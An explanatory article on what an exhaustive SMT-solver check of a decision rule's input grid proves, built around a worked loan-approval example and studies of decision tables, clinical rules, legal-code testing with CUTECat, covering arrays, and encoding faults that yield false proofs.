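# What an exhaustive SMT check of a decision rule's inputs does and does not prove

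## Decision rules, input grids and SMT solvers

A decision rule is a fixed procedure that turns a set of input values into one of a few outcomes. Lenders use decision rules to sort loan applications, hospitals use them to flag prescriptions that depart from a guideline, and cloud providers use them to decide who may open a file. Many of these rules accept only a limited number of different inputs, because each value is something like an age in whole years, an income band or a yes-or-no answer. An auditor of such a rule can check every possible input instead of a sample. One tool for this is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula over numbers, bits and other data. A formula is satisfiable if some values make it true, and the theories are the bodies of mathematics, such as integer arithmetic, that define symbols like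 + and <.

An audit of this kind can prove that no input breaks a stated requirement, which ordinary testing can rarely do. How far the proof applies outside the solver depends on details that are easiest to see in a small example.

### A loan rule with 20,664 cells

Imagine a bank that decides on small loans from four inputs: the applicant's age in whole years, from 18 to 99; monthly income; the number of missed payments, from 0 to 5; and whether the applicant is already a customer. Income could be any amount, so the bank sorts it into 21 bands, numbered 0 to 20. Each band spans 500 euros, except band 20, which covers everything from 10,000 euros upwards. Band 6, for example, runs from 3,000 euros to just under 3,500. Replacing a continuous or very large range with a finite list of values or bands is called discretisation.

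The bank reads the four lines below from the top and applies the first one that fits.

| Line | Condition | Outcome | Cells decided | Ignoring age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | three or more missed payments | refuse | 10,332 | 126 |
| 2 | income band 8 or 9, and not an existing customer | refer to a person | 492 | 6 |
| 3 | income band 6 or higher, and at most one missed payment | approve | 4,592 | 56 |
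| 4 | everything else | refer to a person | 5,248 | 64 |

The input grid is the set of all combinations of the allowed values, each called a cell. This grid has 82 × 21 × 6 × 2 = 20,664 cells. Because income is grouped into bands, one cell can represent many real applicants. For example, applicants earning 3,010 and 3,490 euros are in the same cell if their age, missed payments and customer status match.

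That cell count depends on how finely the inputs are divided and does not measure how deep the audit went. Age appears in none of the four conditions, so the 82 ages multiply the number of cells without adding anything to examine. Only 21 × 6 × 2 = 252 combinations of the other inputs can affect the outcome. If the bank also recorded one of a thousand postcodes but did not use it in the rule, the auditor could truthfully report more than 20 million cells for the same 252 combinations.

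### Looking for one exception

A rule can only be checked against a precise requirement, called a property, such as "no applicant with three or more missed payments gets an approval" or "a higher income never worsens the outcome". Both properties are claims about all inputs, so either is false if it has a single exception, and the auditor searches for one. A concrete input on which the rule breaks the property is called a counterexample. For a property that compares applicants, such as the one about income, the counterexample is a pair of inputs. *Getting Started with Z3*, a tutorial for Microsoft's widely used SMT solver, gives the general principle that a formula is true for all values exactly when its negation has no solution.

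The solver works on a formula that stands for the rule, the encoding. With *a* for age, *b* for income band, *m* for missed payments and *c* for "existing customer", the loan rule becomes a nested choice:

```
outcome = if m ≥ 3 then refuse
          else if (b = 8 or b = 9) and not c then refer
          else if b ≥ 6 and m ≤ 1 then approve
          else refer
```

The auditor adds to this the limits of the grid (18 ≤ *a* ≤ 99, 0 ≤ *b* ≤ 20, 0 ≤ *m* ≤ 5) and the negation of the property (*m* ≥ 3 and outcome = approve). The solver then checks whether any values satisfy all of these constraints together. None do, because *m* ≥ 3 forces the first branch, which yields a refusal.

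*The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026), which specifies the common input language for these solvers, defines three possible answers. `sat` means the solver has found values that make everything true. It prints these values on request, and in an audit they are the counterexample. `unsat` means the solver has established that no such values exist, which is the result for the missed-payments property. `unknown` means the search ended without a conclusion, perhaps because time ran out or because the solver has no complete method for that type of formula.

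An unknown result leaves the property as open as it was before the check, so it is not a weak pass. A solver may still print values if asked for them after unknown, but the standard by Barrett and colleagues requires printed values to satisfy the formulas only after sat. The values are therefore not a counterexample until someone runs the rule on them and confirms that the property fails.

Suppose the auditor now checks a different property, that every existing customer with at most one missed payment gets an approval. This time the result is sat, and the solver might return an 18-year-old customer in income band 0 with no missed payments, whom line 4 refers to a person. The bank has to decide whether this is a defect. It may well want a person to look at applicants with very low incomes, in which case the rule is fine and the property was wrong.

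An unsat result can also reveal a faulty rule. In *Model Checking Clinical Decision Support Systems Using SMT*, Hekmatnejad, Simms and Fainekos (2019) translated the conditions in seven published pieces of clinical decision logic into formulas and used Z3 to check whether each condition could ever hold. One could not. It required the patient's age to be at most 18 and at least 50, presumably a mistake for "between 18 and 50", so no patient could ever have triggered the rule. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also noticed that the rules' format had no explicit way to restrict a patient's age to the ages people actually reach. If the loan encoding omits such limits, the solver can return an applicant aged minus five.

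### Two ways to cover a grid

Explicit enumeration runs the rule on every cell and compares each outcome with the property. For the loan rule, this is a trivial loop of 20,664 steps. A symbolic check sends the solver one query about all the cells, which it answers without checking them individually. In the missed-payments query, one contradiction rules out 10,332 cells at once, regardless of age and income. Either method can cover the whole grid. Enumeration can run the bank's actual program and returns every exception, which for the property about existing customers means 984 cells. The symbolic check examines the encoding and returns one exception, so an auditor who wants another has to exclude the first and run the query again. The choice hardly matters on a grid this small, but on larger grids the methods differ considerably in how much computation they need and how they can go wrong.

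### From decision tables to solvers

People worried about missing combinations of conditions before SMT solvers existed. In 1957, Burton Grad was at General Electric, trying to program the way engineers designed small electric motors. The engineers' habits were inconsistent, and Grad (2016) recalls in *Decision Tables Make for Better Decisions* that neither flow charts nor Boolean algebra would have assured the team that it had covered every combination of conditions that might occur in a future order. His solution was the decision table, with conditions in the upper half, actions in the lower half and a column for each rule.

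Grad's small example is a credit decision. An order goes through if the customer's credit limit is acceptable, or failing that if the payment record is good, or failing that if somebody has given special clearance; otherwise it goes back to the sales department. Three yes-or-no conditions make eight combinations. The table's four columns cover four, two, one and one of these combinations, so counting shows that the table has no gap and no overlap.

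This ease of checking was a large part of the appeal. *The History of Modeling Decisions using Tables (Part 1)* (Vanthienen, 2012) describes how an industry task group summed up the practice in 1982 and advised checking tables for completeness and contradictions before building the program. The group's report already used the term "first-hit tables" for tables like the loan rule, in which the first line that fits applies.

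In the same year, a program did this counting for ONCOCIN, a system that advised physicians at Stanford on chemotherapy under experimental protocols. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes the checker, which tabulated every combination of the values ONCOCIN's rules mentioned. In the paper's worked example, the dose of one drug depends on whether the blood counts are good enough for a full dose, the number of the chemotherapy cycle, and the number of cycles since significant radiation. The rules singled out only the value 1 for the two numbers, so the checker used "1" and "other" for each, which gives eight combinations. It found one combination for which two rules prescribed different doses, one for which two rules duplicated each other, and two for which no rule existed. Suwa and colleagues treated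 such findings as possible errors, because some combinations make no medical sense and an expert had to decide which gaps were real.

Checks for gaps and overlaps are nearly useless for the loan rule. Line 4 covers every applicant the first three lines don't, so there can be no gaps, and the order of the lines resolves every overlap. The rule would pass even if its author had forgotten an important group of applicants, because line 4 would refer them all to a person. Such errors can be found only by checking properties that describe what the bank wants.

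Lamy, Ellini and colleagues (2013), in *Use of the C4.5 machine learning algorithm …*, faced that problem at a larger scale. They tested a French system that compares a doctor's prescription for type 2 diabetes with the national guideline and raises an alert when the two differ. An earlier test had used 796 hand-written cases. This time they generated nearly every combination of the inputs, 147,680 in all, and ran the system on each without using a solver. They reduced continuous measurements to a few ranges divided at the system's thresholds, so body mass index, for instance, became "at most 27" or "above 27". They called the set "almost exhaustive" because they had left out patients with more than one drug intolerance and treatments that combine four drugs.

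Enumeration gave Lamy and colleagues 147,680 outcomes but no way to tell whether they were right, because the standard of correctness was a guideline written in prose. They therefore used a learning algorithm to compress the results, without error, into a decision tree, which is a branching series of questions. The final tree had 60 nodes. Two physicians compared the tree with the guideline and found that it conformed. When the team deliberately deleted rules from the system, the resulting errors appeared in the tree and the physicians spotted them. I would not rely heavily on two physicians' judgment, but a strength of the design is that it tested the running program, including general rules in its code that an inspection of the medical rules alone would have missed. Lamy and colleagues point out that the same method works on any system that accepts inputs and returns outputs, including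 models learned from data.

The core of an SMT solver is the satisfiability problem (SAT): given a formula built from true-or-false variables, find values that make it true. SAT is a standard example of a hard problem in theory, but *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Hecher, Fichte and colleagues, 2023) describes how a breakthrough around 2000 made SAT programs faster by orders of magnitude. SMT solvers add arithmetic, text and other kinds of data, and they have kept improving. According to Barrett's lecture slides, *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (2026), solvers now handle all but 200 of the 3,100 problems about machine arithmetic that were still unsolved in 2010, and more than 2,000 take less than a second each. The slides also describe a present-day use of solvers on decision rules. Zelkova, a tool for cloud access policies, turns a policy on who may read which files into a formula for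 Z3 and another solver, cvc5.

The old table checks translate directly into this language. Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues (2016), in *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables*, wrote them out for a current industry standard, Decision Model and Notation. A table is complete if every input triggers at least one rule:

∀x (rule 1 fires on x ∨ rule 2 fires on x ∨ … ∨ rule p fires on x)

When rule order determines which rule applies, Calvanese and colleagues also check for masked rules. A rule is masked if every input that triggers it also triggers a single higher-priority rule, so it never applies. (No line of the loan rule is masked, since each decides some cells.) To find missing and overlapping regions, they preferred a geometric method that treats each rule as a box in a space with one dimension per input, because a general solver does not by itself list all of these regions, and someone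 repairing a table needs the full list. They tested the method on nine tables of roughly 500 to 1,500 rules, derived from a lending marketplace's records and seeded with errors. The slowest run took about 31 seconds.

Checking every input to the loan rule takes little computation with either method, so the bank could soon announce that it had checked all 20,664 combinations. But the deployed system that an applicant deals with also includes a web form, a database that supplies the missed payments, a program that sorts incomes into bands, and a member of staff who receives the referrals. The remaining question is which claims about that system the check supports.

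## When a finite grid covers every possible input

A check of all 20,664 cells covers all possible applicants only if three conditions hold. Every input that reaches the rule must lie in the grid (closure). The listed inputs must fully determine the outcome. And where one cell stands for many real inputs, such as all the incomes in a band, a single test must be enough for all of them. The audit's results can look clean even when one of these conditions fails.

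### Values outside the list

The loan grid lists ages from 18 to 99. In February 2020 Giovanni Palmiero, who was 100, applied to stay in the United Kingdom after Brexit, and the Home Office's app read his birth year as 2019 instead of 1919. The app then asked for his father's residency details, as Giordano (2020) reported in *100-year-old Italian man told parents must confirm identity for settled status*. The Independent reported a similar problem with an airline's booking system for a passenger born in 1922 (*American Airlines repeatedly mistakes 101-year-old woman for a baby*). In both cases the software converted an unexpected age into an ordinary one. An exhaustive check of ages 0 to 99 could not have caught this error, because the app should ask for a parent's details when the applicant is a baby.

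The loan rule has a gap at the lower end of the age range. It doesn't check age, so the lower limit of 18 exists only in the grid. If the web form accepts a 17-year-old's application, line 3 can approve the loan.

A missing field can do more harm. Suppose the database returns −1, a common code for "unknown", for an applicant with no payment record. Line 1 does not apply, because −1 is less than 3. Line 3 requires at most one missed payment, which −1 satisfies, so the bank approves an applicant in band 12 without knowing anything about their payments. If the database returned "not a number" (NaN) instead, both comparisons would be false and line 4 would refer the applicant to a person. The grid contains neither case. A negative income, which a self-employed applicant with a loss could truthfully enter, is harmless because −200 euros becomes band −1 or band 0, depending on how the sorting program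 rounds, and the rule treats the two alike.

The bank can ensure that the grid covers every input the rule receives by adding a few lines of code directly before the rule to reject any value outside the listed ranges. Alternatively, it can extend the grid with cells for "missing", "under 18" and "100 or over" and decide what should happen in each. Rejection is simpler to check, but it leaves applicants aged 100 or over without a decision, so the bank still needs a requirement for handling the applications the code rejects.

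### Inputs that nobody listed

*Verification and Test Methods for Access Control Policies/Models* (Hu, Kuhn and Yaga, 2017), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a door that opens for employees between 9 am and 5 pm. A grid that lists only employment status has two cells, and the "employee" cell has two outcomes depending on the hour. An auditor who tests that cell during office hours will conclude that employees always get in.

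*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) defines a set of inputs as sufficient if any two situations that agree on those inputs require the same response. If two applicants have the same age, income band, payment record and customer status but different outcomes, that proves the grid lacks a variable. Matching outcomes are much weaker evidence that the grid is complete, since a missing variable may not have changed between the tests.

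Whether the auditor would notice the problem depends on the hidden input. If the bank referred a random one in a hundred approvals to a person for quality control, a single run through the grid would show about 46 referrals among the 4,592 cells that line 3 approves, and the auditor would notice. But the auditor would not detect a new income limit that takes effect on 1 January, however often they repeated the run in December. The remedy in both cases is to make the hidden quantity an input. The date becomes another column of the grid, and the random draw becomes a yes-or-no value that the check has to try both ways.

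Rules that depend on earlier inputs are harder to cover. If the bank stops approving loans after the 200th approval of the day, the outcome for one applicant depends on the applicants before. Each test must then be a sequence of inputs, and there are infinitely many sequences. *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026) studies systems whose response depends on the current input and on one of finitely many internal states. Huang and Peleska prove that if two such systems respond identically to every sequence of inputs from a suitably chosen finite set, they respond identically to every sequence of inputs, even where an input can be any integer.

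To turn this theorem into a finite test, the tester must have, in advance, finite lists that include every condition and output formula needed to describe the system's behaviour, and an upper limit on the number of distinguishable states the system can reach. The tester must also be able to reset the system reliably before each test. The limit on states matters most for the bank. A counter that runs from 0 to 200 approvals has 201 states, so a tester who assumed ten were enough could stop testing long before the cap took effect.

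### A theorem about cells

For grouped inputs such as income, a finite grid covers every possible input only if the rule is also cell-constant, meaning it gives the same outcome for every real input inside a cell. The loan rule as written is cell-constant because it refers to income only by band number. A rule that interpolates between the points of a table lacks this property, since its output can change anywhere between two points.

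Let *X* be the set of inputs that can reach the rule. The grid has finitely many cells, and the auditor tests one input *r* in each. Write P(*x*, *o*) for "outcome *o* is acceptable for input *x*", which is the property to check. Assume the following:

- Closure: every *x* in *X* lies in some cell.
- Completeness of the variables: the outcome is a function f(*x*) of the listed inputs alone.
- Cell-constancy: if *x* and *y* lie in the same cell, then f(*x*) = f(*y*).
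- A property that depends only on the cell: if *x* and *y* lie in the same cell, then P(*x*, *o*) and P(*y*, *o*) are both true or both false, for every outcome *o*.

Theorem: if P(*r*, f(*r*)) holds for the tested input of every cell, then P(*x*, f(*x*)) holds for every *x* in *X*.

Proof: take any *x* in *X*. By closure it lies in a cell, whose tested input is *r*, and the check has established P(*r*, f(*r*)). Cell-constancy gives f(*r*) = f(*x*), so P(*r*, f(*x*)) holds. Since the property depends only on the cell, P(*x*, f(*x*)) holds as well. ∎

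The proof's notation implicitly assumes that the listed inputs are complete, meaning that they determine the outcome. If they don't, there is no function f, and the result for *r* may differ between the day of the test and a week later.

The property being checked must also be constant within each cell. For example, if the requirement is that no applicant earning less than 3,200 euros is approved, testing band 6 at 3,400 euros passes because the requirement doesn't apply at that income. But the written rule approves everyone in band 6 with at most one missed payment (line 2 concerns only bands 8 and 9), including an applicant who earns 3,010 euros. The check misses this exception even though the rule is cell-constant, because the 3,200-euro threshold falls inside band 6 and the grid tests only one income there.

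The same proof works for properties that compare two applicants, using pairs of cells. "A higher income never worsens the outcome" needs one extra step, because two applicants in the same band may have different incomes and the cell does not show whose is higher. If they are otherwise identical, cell-constancy guarantees them the same outcome, so neither is worse off.

### Approval from 3,250 euros

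Suppose the running code differs from the written rule only in that it uses the actual income and approves from 3,250 euros, although band 6 starts at 3,000. The auditor runs this code on every cell, using the bottom of each band as the test value, so band 6 is tested at 3,000 euros. The code returns "refer", and the auditor records "refer" for the whole band.

That result is wrong for everyone earning between 3,250 and 3,500 euros with at most one missed payment. It affects 328 cells (82 ages × two missed-payment values × two customer statuses). The auditor could complete the grid and announce as proved that nobody earning less than 3,500 euros is approved. A 40-year-old who earns 3,300 euros and has no missed payments is a counterexample, and adding more ages or customer statuses to the grid would not have revealed it.

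Other results from the same run remain sound. The code refuses everyone with three or more missed payments, whatever their income, so it is true throughout each cell that none of them is approved, even where the outcome for other applicants in the band varies. The proof requires only that the property be true for all of a cell or for none of it, and cell-constancy is the simplest way to guarantee this.

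Testing both ends of each band would have exposed the discrepancy, because 3,000 and 3,499 euros give different outcomes. If the auditor knows that the outcome never gets worse as income rises within a band, agreement at both ends proves that the whole band has one outcome. Without that knowledge, agreement doesn't prove this, since the code might approve only incomes between 3,100 and 3,200 euros.

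An SMT solver can check cell-constancy directly, by searching for two applicants who share a cell but not an outcome:

```
cell(x) = cell(y)  and  outcome(x) ≠ outcome(y)
```

An unsat result proves that the rule is cell-constant, meaning it gives the same decision for all inputs in the same grid cell. For the running code, the solver returns sat, with a pair of incomes such as 3,000 and 3,250 euros that fall in the same cell but get different decisions. The check works only if the formula represents income as an amount. If it uses a band number instead, the solver returns unsat whatever the code does.

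### Cutting at the thresholds, or following the paths

One fix is to place the cell boundaries where the rule itself changes. The running code compares income with 3,250, 4,000 and 5,000 euros, which gives four ranges. It also distinguishes three groups of missed payments (0 or 1, 2, and 3 or more) and two kinds of customer. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 cells, and the code is constant within each, which was not true of the 20,664 cells they replace. The property being checked may have its own thresholds. To check the claim about 3,500 euros, the auditor adds a boundary there, which brings the total to 30 cells. Lamy and colleagues took this approach in their diabetes study. It depends on finding every comparison in the code, and an auditor who can only submit inputs and read outcomes has no list of those comparisons.

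A tool can also collect the comparisons automatically. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) describes a tool of the same name for Catala, a programming language for laws that define a calculation, such as a tax or a benefit. The tool runs the program on one concrete input and records each condition the program evaluates. It then reverses the last condition and uses the solver Z3 to find an input that takes the other branch. It repeats this until no unexplored path remains. All inputs that satisfy the same recorded conditions follow the same path, so they form a cell whose borders come from the program's conditions.

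In an invented tax law that Goutagny and colleagues use as an illustration, the rate is 20 percent, or 10 percent for incomes up to $10,000, or 15 percent for families with three or more children. The tool generates four tests, two of them at an income of $10,000.01, one cent above the threshold. One test, a family with no income and three children, reveals that two exceptions apply at once and the law does not settle which one wins. (Since lawyers have to check such cases by hand, the tool has an option that looks for round amounts on the same path.)

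The largest program tested with CUTECat implements the French housing benefit for tenants and runs to 19,655 lines, including the accompanying legal text. CUTECat generated 186,390 tests in 6 hours and 37 minutes. Its 1,338,575 solver calls took only 366 seconds in total, and running the program took most of the remaining time. The search found one conflict, which arises when someone shares a single rented bedroom with roommates. A developer had already found this conflict by hand, but the authorities thought the case unlikely and had not said how to resolve it.

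One conflict found in a mature program is little evidence of how many errors the tool would miss, so Goutagny and colleagues also planted errors. They made 20 faulty copies of a smaller version restricted to mainland households with fewer than ten children, and CUTECat found the problem in all 20, after 0.55 seconds on average. However, the tool translates operations on dates and lists only partly into formulas and relies on the concrete run for the rest, which they acknowledge makes the method incomplete.

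Testing every path once does not prove that the amounts are correct. One test is enough for a path where everyone gets the same outcome, such as "approve". But if the outcome is 15 percent of income, one test checks the amount for only one income, and a wrong formula can give the same amount there. Huang and Peleska therefore require test inputs that distinguish the possible output formulas. For example, doubling and squaring both give 4 for an input of 2, but for an input of 7, doubling gives 14 and squaring gives 49.

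### Covering arrays

With many inputs, even a grid cut at the right thresholds can be too large to enumerate. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 combinations, and a hundred have about 10³⁰. But a condition in a rule usually involves only a few inputs, and one test can include many small combinations at once. A covering array of strength *k* is a set of tests in which every combination of values of any *k* inputs occurs at least once. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an array of six tests that contains all four settings of every pair among ten switches. The number of tests grows slowly with the number of inputs. According to Kuhn's *Rule Based Systems and the Intersection of Formal Methods and Testing*, 45 tests cover all three-way combinations of 100 yes-or-no attributes, and 57 are enough for 300.

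Kuhn, Yaga and colleagues (2018) use such arrays for pseudo-exhaustive testing of rule-based systems, which they define as testing all combinations of the values on which a decision depends. Hu and colleagues state the exact assumption in their NIST guide, and it concerns rules in *k*-DNF. A rule in this form grants access if at least one of its terms is true, and each term joins at most *k* conditions with "and". For example, "an employee who is a US citizen, or an auditor" is in 2-DNF.

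The method uses two sets of tests. The first has one test per term, which makes that term true and all others false, so that no other term can grant access and mask a fault. The second is a covering array of strength *k* made up only of inputs the rule should deny. If the program contains a wrong term with at most *k* conditions that grants access to someone the rule would deny, some test in the array satisfies that term, and the program wrongly returns "grant". In an example with five attributes and two terms of three conditions each, the method uses 2 tests for the terms and 14 for the denials instead of all 32 combinations.

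Hu and colleagues state that the two sets together detect every added, deleted or altered fault with up to *k* conditions, but only some faults with more. The limit therefore applies to mistakes in the running program as well as to the written rule. If a programmer leaves a back door that opens for one combination of five attributes, three-way tests may miss it, even though every term of the official policy has at most three conditions.

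This limit on faults is usually an empirical assumption. Kuhn and Okun, in *Pseudo-Exhaustive Testing for Software*, tried the idea on a module of an aircraft collision-avoidance system with 12 inputs, for which researchers had prepared faulty versions. They chose one value from each range of the larger inputs, which left 230,400 possible tests. Covering all six-way combinations took 10,902 tests. Of 38 distinct faults, the pairwise tests found 20, the three-way tests 28 and the four-way tests 34. The five-way tests found 36, and the weaker sets found the other two. Finding all 38 was partly luck, because a model checker filled in the inputs that a combination left open, and those values could happen to expose a fault that a stronger set missed.

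A covering array would not help much with the loan rule. The rule's outcomes depend on up to three inputs at once, and covering every combination of age, income band and missed payments alone takes 82 × 21 × 6 = 10,332 tests, half the grid. Covering arrays save more when there are many inputs with few values each. A small array is also harder to find when some combinations cannot occur. Serra and colleagues explain that finding the smallest array that covers all pairs of on-off settings is easy when every pair is possible, but becomes NP-hard (no known method is fast in all cases) once some pairs are forbidden.

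### Eleven blocks or fifteen

The result of the whole audit can also depend on which combinations of values can occur. Simas examined a decision tree that classifies images of handwritten digits. Each image has 8 × 8 pixels, divided into sixteen 2 × 2 blocks. A preparatory step adds up the pixels in each block and rounds the sum to one of four values. (A designer can build such rounding into a neural network too.) The fitted tree has 121 leaves, the end points at which it returns a digit. It classifies only 76.7 percent of new images correctly. The audit concerned how many of the sixteen blocks are enough to determine the tree's prediction in every case, whether or not that prediction is correct.

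The 540 held-out images gave 510 distinct inputs, and eleven blocks suffice on these. If every combination of block values counts as an input, there are 4¹⁶ inputs, about 4.3 billion, and the minimum for the same tree rises to fifteen. The eleven-block set that Simas selected leaves out blocks 1, 4, 5, 13 and 14. For each of these except block 13, some pair of inputs differs only in that block and receives different predictions.

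This can be established by comparing pairs of leaves instead of checking all 4.3 billion inputs. Each leaf corresponds to a box, which gives a range of allowed values for every block, and the prediction is constant within that box. A block is necessary if two boxes with different predictions overlap in all fifteen other blocks. The 121 leaves form only 7,260 pairs.

A smaller example from the same paper shows why the number rises. A vehicle controller has two hazard sensors. It brakes when both read 0, steers when only the second reads 1, and continues when the first reads 1. If the sensors always agree, either one is enough to tell braking from continuing, but if they can disagree, the controller needs both. Observed data tend to lack such mixed cases, so an input can look redundant because another input has always varied with it in the data.

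The right choice between the two digit audits depends on the claim being checked. The 510 images are a tiny part of what the program would accept, while the full product, as Simas notes, includes patterns that are implausible as handwriting. For a requirement that must hold for every input, the larger set is safer, because a proof for all 4.3 billion combinations also covers any selection from them. Its counterexamples need checking, however, since those inputs may never occur. A claim that something is possible carries over from the smaller set to the larger one. If block 2 changes a prediction among the observed images, it is necessary on the full product too.

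An auditor can exclude impossible combinations from the grid. Some of the French tests described overseas households in housing zone 3, although, as far as Goutagny and colleagues know, all overseas territories are in zone 2. They suggest that lawyers identify such cases so that programmers can rule them out, which would also speed up the search. Each exclusion adds an assumption that the remaining grid covers every possible input. If the government later moved one territory to zone 3, the check would no longer cover the people who live there.

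## Whether the formula matches the system in use

An SMT solver checks a formula rather than running the bank's program, so an unsat result applies only to that formula. For the result to hold for a loan applicant, the formula must match the source code, and the source code must match the program installed on the bank's servers. The program's inputs must also describe the applicant correctly, and the letter the applicant receives must state the program's decision. The solver's output doesn't show whether any of these conditions hold. A badly wrong formula can even make more properties provable than a correct one.

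### Writing the loan rule as a formula

The bank's program starts from an amount in euros and a database record that may be missing. A formula that includes both looks like this in SMT-LIB, the solvers' common input language. Operators come before their arguments, and `ite` means if-then-else.

```
(declare-const income Int)       ; euros per month
(declare-const has_record Bool)  ; is there a payment record?
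(declare-const missed Int)       ; missed payments in the record
(declare-const customer Bool)

(define-fun b () Int (ite (>= income 10000) 20 (div income 500)))
(define-fun m () Int (ite has_record missed 2))

(define-fun outcome () Int       ; 0 refuse, 1 refer, 2 approve
  (ite (>= m 3) 0
  (ite (and (or (= b 8) (= b 9)) (not customer)) 1
  (ite (and (>= b 6) (<= m 1)) 2
       1))))

(assert (and (>= income 0) (<= 0 missed 5)))
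(assert (and (not has_record) (not (= outcome 1))))
(check-sat)
```

The formula omits age, which no condition uses. The definition of `m` defaults to two missed payments when the record is missing, and the rule refers everyone with two missed payments to a person. The first `assert` sets the ranges. The second has the solver search for an applicant without a record who gets anything other than a referral, and the solver returns unsat.

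Suppose the loading code doesn't handle missing records, and the programming language fills an empty number field with 0. Applicants without a record then appear to have paid everything on time, and line 3 approves those in band 12. The solver still returns unsat because it checks a formula that uses 2 for a missing record instead of the program's 0.

The formula must also preserve the order of the lines. Nesting them reproduces "the first line that fits", since each condition matters only where the earlier ones fail. Writing each line as a separate statement (three or more missed payments implies refuse, band 8 or 9 without being a customer implies refer, and so on) causes contradictions where the lines overlap. For a new customer in band 8 with no missed payments, line 2 requires a referral and line 3 an approval. No outcome satisfies both, so the formula excludes this applicant. The same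 happens in 820 of the 20,664 cells. If the auditor then checks whether everyone in band 6 or higher with at most one missed payment gets an approval, the solver returns unsat even though the claim is false. The bank refers new customers in bands 8 and 9, and those are exactly the applicants the formula excludes.

Language models make similar mistakes when they write encodings. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains a model to work with a solver, lists the errors of a small general model on a puzzle about assigning sales representatives to three zones. The model wrote `if` where the language requires `ite`, which a solver rejects. It also joined "Kim is in zone 1", "Kim is in zone 2" and "Kim is in zone 3" with "and" where it meant "or". That is legal but contradictory, and in an audit it would make every query unsat. A quick check is to run the query once without the negated property, which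 should give sat because some applicants exist. This would catch the contradiction about Kim but miss the 820 lost cells, because the other 19,844 still satisfy the formula.

A program that translates rules automatically avoids typing errors, but it can handle only the constructs its developers anticipated. The translator that Hekmatnejad and colleagues built for clinical rules fully supported logic, arithmetic, comparisons and text, partially supported lists and intervals, barely supported calculations with time, and did not support aggregation, such as counting. Their printed example also contains a subtle mistranslation. The condition requires an adult patient with no recorded adverse reaction to a class of heart drugs, and the formula expresses "the list of reactions has an entry" as "some *x* equals the first element of the list". In a solver, even an empty list has a first element,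 with an unspecified value, so the test is true of every list and the formula as printed rules out every patient. Hekmatnejad and colleagues report only one unsatisfiable condition, the one with the contradictory ages, so their tool presumably ran something different from the printed formula.

### Integers, fractions and machine numbers

The type `Int` in the formula has no largest value, but numbers in a program usually do. Suppose the bank's program stores monthly income as a signed 16-bit number, which runs from −32,768 to 32,767. An income of 40,000 euros wraps round to 40,000 − 65,536 = −25,536, and line 4 refers the applicant to a person. The solver proves with unbounded integers that every existing customer who earns at least 3,000 euros and has at most one missed payment gets an approval, but with 16-bit arithmetic it finds a counterexample, such as an income of 32,768 euros. The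 auditor has to keep the true income in a wider type and cut it to 16 bits where the program does. If the formula declares the true income itself as a 16-bit number, 40,000 cannot occur and the check no longer finds the error.

In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents translate functions of the standard Python interpreter, which is written in C, into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. One function computes the length of a range of numbers. Its Lean translation replaces ordinary addition and subtraction with operations that wrap around at 2⁶⁴, as they do in the C code.

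Fractions cause a different problem. Suppose the bank adds a condition that loan repayments may take up at most 30 percent of income, and the program adds 0.1 for an existing loan to 0.2 for the new one. Standard 64-bit floating-point numbers cannot represent these values exactly. The sum is 0.30000000000000004, which is above the stored value of 0.3, so the program rejects an applicant who is exactly at the limit. A solver that uses exact fractions computes 1/10 + 2/10 = 3/10 and proves that such applicants pass. Rounding has also led verifiers for neural networks to wrong results. Solvers can reason about floating-point numbers bit by bit, though usually more slowly. For a rule about money, it is simpler for the program to count in whole cents and whole percentage points. The program and the solver can then both use integers, and their results will match as long as the program's integers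 don't overflow.

### A proof about a constant

Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, encountered a translation fault that produced many false proofs. They used a language model to write short Python programs that control hot steel rolling in a simulator. A slab passes between rollers repeatedly until it reaches a target thickness, and before each pass the program chooses how much to reduce the thickness, how long to wait and how fast to roll. An audit tool translated 174 programs into formulas for the solver Z3 and checked each against a list of requirements.

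One requirement was that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction, all else being equal. To check this, the tool translates the program twice, with separate variables for slab A and slab B. It sets all inputs equal except the thickness, makes A thicker, and has Z3 search for a case in which A gets the smaller reduction. For 63 programs, including the one that scored best in the simulator, Z3 found no such case and the tool reported a proof.

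The best program violates the requirement. With a target of 5 mm, it requests a 2.0 mm pass for a slab of 7.00 mm but a 0.7 mm pass for a slab of 7.05 mm. The program can choose reductions only in steps of 0.1 mm, from a list of currently permitted values called the mask. At 7.00 mm, the remaining 2.0 mm is on the list, so the program finishes in one pass. At 7.05 mm, 2.05 mm remains and the largest permitted value is 2.0 mm, so the finishing step does not apply. The program then uses a general formula for gentle rolling, thickness × (1 − e^−0.1), which gives about 0.67 mm and rounds to 0.7 mm.

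The tool missed this because its translator could not follow operations on the mask and carried on regardless. Much simplified, the program had this pattern:

```
reduction = 0
reduction = choose_from_mask(mask, wanted)
return reduction
```

The translator failed on the second line and kept the value from the first. It also skipped every if-statement whose condition it could not translate, including any result returned inside it. The resulting formula described a controller that always requests a reduction of 0. Z3 correctly found that 0 is never less than 0 and returned unsat. The same fault led the tool to report violations for another 45 programs, and those reports were equally invalid. For a requirement about waiting times, the tool compared a fixed formula with itself instead of with the program, so it proved the requirement for all 174 programs.

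Siboni and colleagues found the faults when they ran the audit on the whole collection. The repaired translator keeps a variable only if it can determine the value on every path to the current statement, and otherwise leaves the requirement to random testing. The waiting-time requirement then held for 98 programs. The translator left the thickness requirement to random testing for all 174 programs because each takes its reduction from the mask. The tests, on 207 inputs each, found violations in 13 programs but missed the one in the best program.

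One extra query would have exposed the fault. If the auditor asks the solver for any input at which the best program requests a reduction above 0, the faulty formula yields unsat, but a single run of the program shows that such an input exists. The equivalent check for the loan rule is to ask the solver for one applicant per line of the table and run the program on all four.

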